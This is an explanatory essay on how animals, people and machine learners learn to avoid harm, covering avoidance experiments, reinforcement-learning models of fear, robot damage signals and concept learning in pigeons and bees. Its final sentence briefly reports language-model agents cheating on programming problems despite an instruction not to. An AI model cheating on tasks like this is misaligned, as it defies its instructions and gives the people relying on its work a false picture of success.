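Rats that learn to avoid a shock by pressing a lever often keep pressing long after their last shock. This is puzzling because pressing then seems to bring them nothing, and animals usually stop making a response that brings nothing, as when they stop pressing a lever for food once the food stops coming.

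The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer offered an explanation called two-factor theory. First, the rat learns to fear the light that comes before the shock. Then it learns that pressing turns off the light, and the drop in fear reinforces pressing. On this theory, the rat presses to escape the light, so pressing has a consequence even when no shock comes.

Two-factor theory can explain a result that Solomon found puzzling. Rats that have learned to run to avoid a shock may run more when a researcher punishes running with the same shock. The shock would renew the fear that makes them run. In one experiment using shocks and a loud horn, rats stopped running sooner when the punishment was the one they had not learned to run from.

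But the theory also predicts that successful avoidance should gradually weaken. Each time the rat presses in time, it sees the light and gets no shock, so it should become less afraid of the light and have less reason to press. In experiments by Solomon and others in the 1950s, some dogs kept jumping a barrier for hundreds of trials after the shocks had ended, and they no longer looked afraid. Leon Kamin and colleagues found in 1963 that rats that had avoided 27 shocks in a row feared the signal less than rats that had avoided nine. Animals may therefore need fear to learn to avoid something, but not to keep avoiding it.

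Estes raised a different objection to extending the theory to punishment. Under the theory, a punished rat stops pressing the lever because it has learned to do something else that reduces its fear, such as backing away. Estes argued that nobody had observed rats learning such a response, and that punishment usually works much faster than avoidance learning.

Avoidance does not always persist. Solomon describes rats that could avoid a shock by lifting a paw. Each success weakened the response, and a few more shocks brought it back. The rats never avoided more than 30% of the shocks. Dogs needed 200 to 600 trials to learn to avoid a shock by lifting a paw, but many needed only 5 to 15 when they had to move to the other side of a cage. Solomon concluded that animals learn avoidance poorly when the required action is a reflex and well when it is more deliberate.

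One alternative to two-factor theory is that the animal learns to expect no shock if it presses the lever and a shock if it doesn't. Each success confirms the first expectation and leaves the second untested, so the animal gets no evidence against either. Another alternative is that avoiding harm is itself rewarding. In a 1975 experiment that supports this, a signal that animals had received after avoiding a shock could later serve as a reward for other behaviour.

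Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, looked for signs in the brains of 16 people that avoiding a bad outcome is rewarding. In some trials, participants chose between an action with a 60% chance of winning a dollar and one with a 30% chance. In others, they chose between a 60% and a 30% chance of avoiding the loss of a dollar. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that responds to rewards, rose after both wins and avoided losses, and fell after losses and missed wins. This pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how surprising each outcome was. That matters because relief that depended on surprise would fade once avoidance became routine.

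The result fits the idea that success keeps avoidance going, but it doesn't show that this brain activity made people repeat their choices. Participants were also worse at learning to avoid losses than at learning to win. Even the better choice failed 40% of the time, so they kept losing money. The experiment didn't test the most puzzling case, where avoidance continues after the harm has stopped completely.

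### Disliking the harm without learning its cause

An animal may keep doing something that hurts it because it doesn't mind the pain much or because it wants the reward too badly. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested both explanations in 48 rats. The rats first learned to press two levers for food. For the next six days, one lever also occasionally set off a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in a shock. The other lever set off a different signal, with no shock. Both levers still produced food, so the rats were better off pressing the safe one.

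Only 15 rats learned this well. The other 33 pressed both levers a little less than before and showed no such preference for the safe one. The two groups had worked equally hard for food before the shocks began, and they were equally afraid of the signal, since both stopped pressing when it came on. The 33 rats behaved much like rats that get shocks whatever they do. The researchers think these rats most likely never learned that pressing a particular lever caused the shocks. But the rats couldn't say what they knew, so they might have known the cause and been unable to stop pressing.

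People can say what they know, so Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues turned the experiment into a computer game called "Planets and Pirates" (*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 2021). Players clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, each click on one planet also had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet were equally likely to bring a harmless ship. In half of the encounters, the player could buy a shield for 50 points.

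The researchers analysed the results of 135 students, after excluding 110 others who answered too quickly or slowly or failed attention checks. By the end, 43 "sensitive" players strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 "insensitive" players did not. The insensitive players disliked the attacks as much as the others did and knew which ship attacked, but most of them hadn't worked out which planet brought that ship. They also used shields against both ships, although only one was dangerous. On average they gained no points after the attacks began, while the sensitive players gained many.

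Questionnaires on impulsiveness, anxiety and other traits didn't distinguish the two groups, but players' beliefs about which planet caused the attacks predicted their group 85% of the time. This is only a correlation, and the players' behavior may have shaped their beliefs, because people who click mostly on one planet get better evidence about it.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in three further experiments in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*. After the usual attacks, they told the players which planet brought the pirates, checked that the players had understood, and let them play again.

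| | Players | Avoided the dangerous planet before being told | Avoided it only after being told | Largely failed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 167 | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Second experiment | 143 | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Third experiment | 94 | 33 | 39 | 22 |

Of the 300 players who hadn't learned from the attacks, 191 (64%) changed their behaviour once they knew the cause. This is good evidence that they hadn't learned earlier because they didn't know the cause. The other 109 had passed the same check, but many still blamed the safe planet for attacks when the researchers asked again later. They seem to have trusted their own experience more than what they had just read.

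The third experiment compared rare, severe attacks with frequent, mild ones. For some players, a click on the dangerous planet had a 10% chance of bringing an attack that cost 40% of their points. For others, it had a 40% chance of bringing an attack that cost 10%. The expected loss per click was the same:

0.10 × 0.40 = 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

Players were better at avoiding frequent, mild attacks than rare, severe ones. When attacks are rare, most clicks on the dangerous planet are harmless, so the cause is harder to spot. Lost points are a mild harm, and these players were mostly students, so the proportions may not apply to real injuries. But the finding casts doubt on the idea that people learn to avoid a harm simply because it is severe.

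### Similar cues and new places

An animal that has learned to fear one danger usually responds to similar things too, which is called generalisation. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner frightened a baby, "Little Albert", with a loud noise whenever he touched a white rat. He later became upset at a rabbit and a fur coat as well. They tested only one child, but later experiments with many animals and people confirmed that fear spreads to similar cues and is weaker when the cues are less alike.

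Avoidance may carry over to new situations less than the pursuit of a reward does. Solomon describes experiments by Neal Miller and his students in which rats learned to run down an alley for food and then stopped because of shocks. When the researchers moved them to a similar alley, the rats started running again. The habit of running to food had carried over better than the reluctance to run. Alex Turner suspects a similar difference between positive values and prohibitions.

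Solomon thought these experiments did not test punishment fairly. The rats had practised running the whole length of the alley for food, but got the shock near the end and never had to practise running away from it. He suggested continuing the shock until the rat had run all the way back to the start. He predicted, but had not yet tested, that avoidance would then carry over as well as running for food did.

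Fear can also spread too far. Shmuel Lissek and colleagues found in 2010 that people with panic disorder, after learning that a ring of one size came before a shock, reacted to rings of other sizes more strongly than healthy people did. No sharp line separates excessive fear from sensible caution. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017) point out in *Modeling Trait Anxiety* that no objective rule determines when anxiety is appropriate, because that depends on what a person has learned about danger over a lifetime.

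Four of the 48 rats in the two-lever experiment showed something similar. At first they nearly stopped pressing either lever, but by the last two days they were pressing the safe lever as often as they had before the shocks, and they avoided the dangerous one more than any other group did. An animal can find out that something is harmless only if it sometimes goes near it, and these rats could correct their mistake because they still tried the safe lever occasionally.

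Researchers can reduce a fear through extinction, which means repeatedly presenting the signal without the shock. But the fear can return after a delay, after a few new shocks, or in a different place. The return in a different place is called renewal. According to *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, earlier studies found that the effects of a delay and a change of place add up.

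Punished behaviour returns in the same way. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally describe experiments in which rats learned to press a lever in one box and were then punished for it in another. The rats started pressing again when they were back in the first box, and also in a third box where they had never received food or shocks. Leaving the box where they were punished is therefore enough to make rats press again, even if they don't return to the box where they learned to press.

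The psychologist Mark Bouton, who has studied renewal since the late 1970s, argues that extinction doesn't erase the original lesson. The animal learns a second, conflicting lesson and ties it more closely than the first to the place where it was learned. In a fear experiment, the second lesson is that the signal is now safe, so the animal's fear returns in other places. The animal in the three-box experiment learns second that pressing hurts, so it presses again when it is somewhere else.

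## Where animal and machine learning from harm agree and differ

Psychologists use an equation to describe much of how animals learn from harm, and computer scientists use the same equation to train machines. But a rat and a robot that follow it can still behave differently after a burn, because the equation doesn't specify how they store what they learn or what they knew beforehand.

### Learning from surprise

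The equation comes from a theory of conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, apply it to fear:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ o − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the outcome an animal expects in situation s, for instance when a warning light comes on. The actual outcome, o, is −1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and α is the learning rate. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. With α at 0.3, three shocks in a row lower the expectation from 0 to −0.3, −0.51 and −0.66. The animal learns less from each shock because it increasingly expects one.

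To model punishment, researchers replace V(s) with Q(s, a), the outcome the animal expects from taking action a. The result is the Q-learning update for an action that ends the episode. The same rule can therefore describe a rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever and a robot that gets a penalty for touching a stove. Some physical evidence supports the rule. Yamamori and Robinson report that activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, follows the rule's prediction errors, and that people's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, follows V(s).

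People's behaviour usually fits the rule better if the learning rate rises after a surprise and falls when events are predictable:

α ← η |prediction error| + (1 − η) α

When η is 0.3, an unexpected shock raises the learning rate α from 0.3 to 0.51, and a fully expected outcome lowers it to 0.21. Developers of neural networks usually set the learning rate themselves or lower it on a schedule. Sutton proposed that a network should learn its own step sizes (learning rates), which would make machines more like people in this respect.

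The basic rule can't explain why fear returns after extinction. Once enough harmless trials have brought V(s) back to about 0, it holds no record that the light used to come before a shock. Bouton's explanation, that the animal keeps the old lesson and adds a second one, requires at least two stored values. In studies that Yamamori and Robinson review, fear was less likely to return in people who tended to revise the old lesson than in people who tended to add a new one. In rodents, it was less likely to return if the shocks had tapered off gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Neural networks tend instead to lose old lessons when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

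### Why avoidance can outlast the danger

If an animal learned only a single value for the warning light, avoidance should end soon after the shocks stop. With a learning rate (α) of 0.3, seven trials without a shock would reduce the animal's fear by more than 90%, but avoidance often lasts much longer.

Temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that includes Q-learning, can account for this. It divides a trial into moments and uses the value of each moment to update the one before:

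V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The symbols r, γ and s′ mean the same as in Q-learning. Many models of avoidance combine a critic that uses this rule with an actor that learns which response to make. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* points out that such models contain elements of Mowrer's two-factor theory of fear and escape.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of a rodent that can jump over a barrier to safety. A light comes on at moment 1. If the animal stays, it passes through moments 2 to 5 and gets a shock at moment 6. Jumping takes a little effort. After several shocks, the bad value of moment 6 spreads back to moment 1, and the animal learns to jump as soon as the light comes on.

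Suppose the shocks now stop. An animal that jumps at moment 1 never reaches moments 2 to 6, so it can't discover that they have become harmless, and their values stay bad. It corrects them only when it occasionally jumps late by mistake. If it jumps at moment 3 and nothing bad has happened, moment 3 becomes a little less frightening and the animal is more likely to wait that long again. The jumps come later and later until the animal stops jumping.

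Real rodents behaved in much the same way. They first received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The researchers then let them jump and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the rodents still jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping early for many more trials, but by about trial 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. A standard learning model can therefore explain why avoidance lasts so long and why it eventually ends.

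The rodents stopped avoiding the danger only after they had learned from their mistakes that it was gone, whereas Lipton and colleagues' deep Q-networks returned to a danger that was still there. The simulated rodent has a separate value for each moment, like a table of Q-learning estimates, so what it has learned about the danger doesn't change while it stays away.

The simulation fits people with anxiety disorders less well, since their avoidance may never fade and can even grow. Moutoussis and colleagues show with Bayes' rule why growth is hard to explain. Let p be a person's belief that a situation is safe, and q the chance that a dangerous situation would do no harm on a given visit. After a harmless visit, the belief should become

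p / [ p + q(1 − p) ]

If p is 10% and q is 50%, one harmless visit raises the belief to 18% and a second raises it to 31%. Staying away provides no evidence, so it can slow this process but not reverse it. The researchers suggest that anxious people may count a harmless visit as a near miss. Someone who expects ridicule in a coffee shop might leave thinking they were almost ridiculed. The researchers propose experiments to test this but report no results.

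Avoidance can also be a problem when the original lesson was right but the world has changed. In the simulation, blocking the jump while the shocks were off forced the animal through all six moments, similar to exposure therapy. This only had to reduce the fear enough for the animal to start testing the situation for itself.

### Adding fear to a reward-seeking learner

Ordinary reinforcement learning lets an agent trade damage for reward, as the Seaquest agent seemed to do, but an animal that dies early never collects the later reward. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, tested whether a separate fear system would help. Their agent combines ordinary Q-learning with a second set of values, V_p(s), that predicts only pain. It scores each action as follows:

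- withdrawing: (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s)
- any other action: (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

The weight on fear, ω, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose Q is 0.5 for going forward and 0.3 for withdrawing, and V_p is 0.4. With ω at 0.2, going forward scores 0.40 and withdrawing scores 0.32. With ω at 0.5, the scores are 0.25 and 0.35, so the agent now prefers to withdraw. Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear also has a separate predictor of danger, but uses it to change the values the agent learns, whereas this system uses its predictor directly when choosing an action.

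The agent sets ω by how surprising recent events have been. It keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors and multiplies it by a constant κ:

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

It is therefore cautious when its predictions are poor and relies more on Q-learning as they improve.

The researchers tested agents on a grid where reaching the goal earned 1 point and each painful square took away 0.1. Agents moved in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, raising a fixed weight ω as far as 0.5 reduced total pain, but the agent took more steps to reach the goal. With ω at 0.9, the agent was so fearful that it did badly on both measures. The agent with a variable ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because the random moves kept causing some surprises.

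Fear also reduced the reward agents collected. In a maze with 0.1 points on the left and 1 point on the right, the way to the larger reward crossed a painful patch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear went to each side about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear rose, agents chose the larger reward less often and learned less about the route to it. Mahajan and colleagues call the fear memory "un-erasable", meaning that rewards can't cancel it, but it can still fade because each painless visit to a square lowers V_p.

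The comparison favours the fearful agents in one respect, because they had information about the grid that the plain agent didn't. It came from a controller that the researchers first trained in the same grid, with pain but no reward, to decide which actions count as withdrawing. The researchers intend this training as a stand-in for evolution. They also tuned κ for each environment, so the results show that a good setting exists, but not that an agent could find it alone.

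They then looked for the same pattern in 28 people, who saw jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice led to an electric shock 80% of the time, and the right choice 20% of the time. For two of the colours, however, the chance of a shock during the first half of the 240 trials was 50% whatever people did. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

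Direct measures of people's choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of fear. But when the researchers fitted models to the data, the one with a variable weight on fear fitted best, ahead of one with a fixed weight. This is modest evidence, because uncertainty always fell from the first half of the session to the second, and anything else that declined over the session could produce a similar fit. The researchers also accept that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave in the same way, so the results don't show that a learner needs a separate fear system.

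### Damage as a penalty or as information

Letting the learner sense harm is another way to treat it as more than a negative number. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets. Bending a joint close to its limit counted as potential damage. The researchers call the damage signal nociception, a term that doesn't imply that the robot feels pain.

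All the robots received a reward for reaching the target. Some also received a penalty when a joint came near its limit, some received the damage signal as an extra input, and some received both. The input identified which joint was at risk and in which direction, while the penalty only lowered the robot's score.

| Compared with reward alone | Speed of learning | Potential damage during learning |
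|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 44% slower | 50% more |
| Damage signal as input | About the same | About the same |
| Both | 19% slower | 27% more |

The penalty thus led to more of the behaviour it was meant to prevent. After training, robots with only the damage signal missed the target by 31% less than robots with only the reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robots with only the damage signal did expose their joints to significantly less potential damage than robots trained with the penalty.

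Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that information is lost in the single score. A reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 gives the same score as a reward of 10 with no penalty. The learning method may also be partly responsible. It adjusts the robot's movements only when an outcome is better than expected, so a penalty can't directly make a bad movement less likely. They also discuss an earlier study by Tamosiunaite and colleagues, in which penalising joints at their limits made a robot learn faster. That robot also earned rewards for getting closer to the target, which gave it more guidance.

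The experiment shows that a learner may need to know what the damage was as well as how bad it was, not that penalties are harmful in general. Many players of the "Planets and Pirates" game also disliked the harm without knowing its cause.

### Whether good avoiders need abstract concepts

An animal can respond sensibly to new cases that look enough like old ones, even without an abstract concept. In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) studied how well pigeons can do this. The birds sorted striped discs into two categories. In some tasks only one property mattered, such as the tilt of the stripes. In others the birds had to use both tilt and stripe width, a combination that is hard to state as a simple rule.

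People learn the first kind of task much faster because they can find the rule, but pigeons learned both kinds at the same speed. *Categorization* describes an earlier experiment with the same result.

Once the pigeons got 85% right in both categories, the researchers changed the boundary between the categories. The pigeons stayed accurate on discs whose category hadn't changed, started near chance on unfamiliar ones, and did much worse than chance on those that had switched. They had to relearn each region separately, whereas a bird that discovered the new rule should have improved on all the discs together.

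Turner and Wasserman reproduced these results with a network that had one hidden layer and two adjustable parameters. Each disc activated a small region of the layer, and prediction errors strengthened or weakened the links between that region and the two answers. The network also matched the birds when the categories formed two concentric rings and when the researchers cut the rings into eight pieces. Between the rings, where a disc resembled both categories, pigeons were only about 60% correct.

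The researchers tested only one associative model and acknowledge that pigeons might use more complex strategies in other conditions. Evidence is mixed on whether pigeons can concentrate on the property that matters. In *Focused and distributed* (2026), where the birds pecked suggested that they can, but a model of their choices suggested that they spread their attention more widely.

A robot that learned like these pigeons could avoid a new stove that looked like the old one. It would probably touch the kettle, which looks different, and if someone replaced the hot stove with a cold one of the same design, the robot would need many trials to adjust.

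Honeybees provide better evidence of abstraction. Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett (2001), in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*, trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze with a colour at the entrance and a colour in each arm. The arm that matched the entrance contained sugar water. After 60 trials, the bees also chose the matching arm when the maze contained striped patterns they had never seen there. Bees trained on smells could match colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that was different. They were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

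Critics have suggested that the bees were only showing "flower constancy", the habit of staying with a kind of flower that has provided food. In *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, Giurfa (2021) replies that the colour at the entrance never brought a reward, and that the habit couldn't explain why bees can learn to choose the arm that differs from the entrance. He also argues that a simple association between a colour and sugar wouldn't carry over to new patterns.

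A simple network can nevertheless do the same. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a network based on the bee's brain, where certain cells respond up to 50% less to something the bee has just seen or smelled. A second group of cells in the network becomes active only when the total response of the first group is strong, which means the stimulus is new. The network then learns whether to approach or avoid whatever activates the second group. The total doesn't depend on which colour or pattern the bee sees, so what the network learns also applies to new colours and patterns. Simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real ones and also applied what they had learned to new stimuli.

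The researchers set the threshold that made the second group detect novelty, so the network learned how to respond to novelty but not how to recognise it. Its ability is also narrow, because it lasts only as long as the weaker response. Real bees remember the sample for about five seconds, while capuchin monkeys can match things regardless of the delay. But the network represents a relation that it can apply to things that look nothing like its training examples, so that relation is a concept in the sense used here, though a very limited one.

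These studies involved sorting pictures and finding sugar, so they don't show that bees or pigeons use concepts to avoid harm. Rats don't seem to need an abstract concept to learn to avoid a poisonous taste after one meal, and the students who kept visiting the pirates' planet did so despite having many abstract concepts. Avoidance may depend more on whether the learner represents the particular property that makes something dangerous, such as heat, than on whether it has a general idea of "same" or "different".

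### What each learner starts with

An animal doesn't start from nothing, so it is misleading to compare how many harmful experiences an animal and a machine need before they learn. Evolution has already connected some harms with likely causes, such as illness with taste, and some threats with suitable responses. In one experiment that Yamamori and Robinson describe, people had to either press a button or refrain from pressing it to avoid an unpleasant sound. They found it easier to learn to press when the sound was already playing, and easier to learn not to press when it was still to come. These tendencies help or hinder learning depending on whether they suit the situation. A network with random starting weights has no such tendencies, although developers can add some, as Mahajan and colleagues did with withdrawal.

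Animals also start an experiment with what they have learned during their own lives. Giurfa notes that the bees in such experiments are experienced foragers, which may have learned useful things about colours and landmarks before entering a maze. The count of 60 trials does not include that earlier learning.

An animal also keeps learning while it uses what it knows, so it is closer to a network still in training, or to an agent with notes, than to a released language model on its own.

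Unlike a newly built robot, a language model has read about burns, poison and electric shocks, though it has never encountered them. It may therefore avoid a danger the first time one comes up. Researchers studying whether a model learns from harm would need to measure its behavior before the penalty, or they might attribute to the penalty something the model had already learned from text.

The nearest human equivalent is being told about a danger. In the pirate game, this was enough for most, but not all, of the players who hadn't learned from the attacks. Language models can also fail to act on what they have read, as when agents cheated on programming problems after reading an instruction not to.
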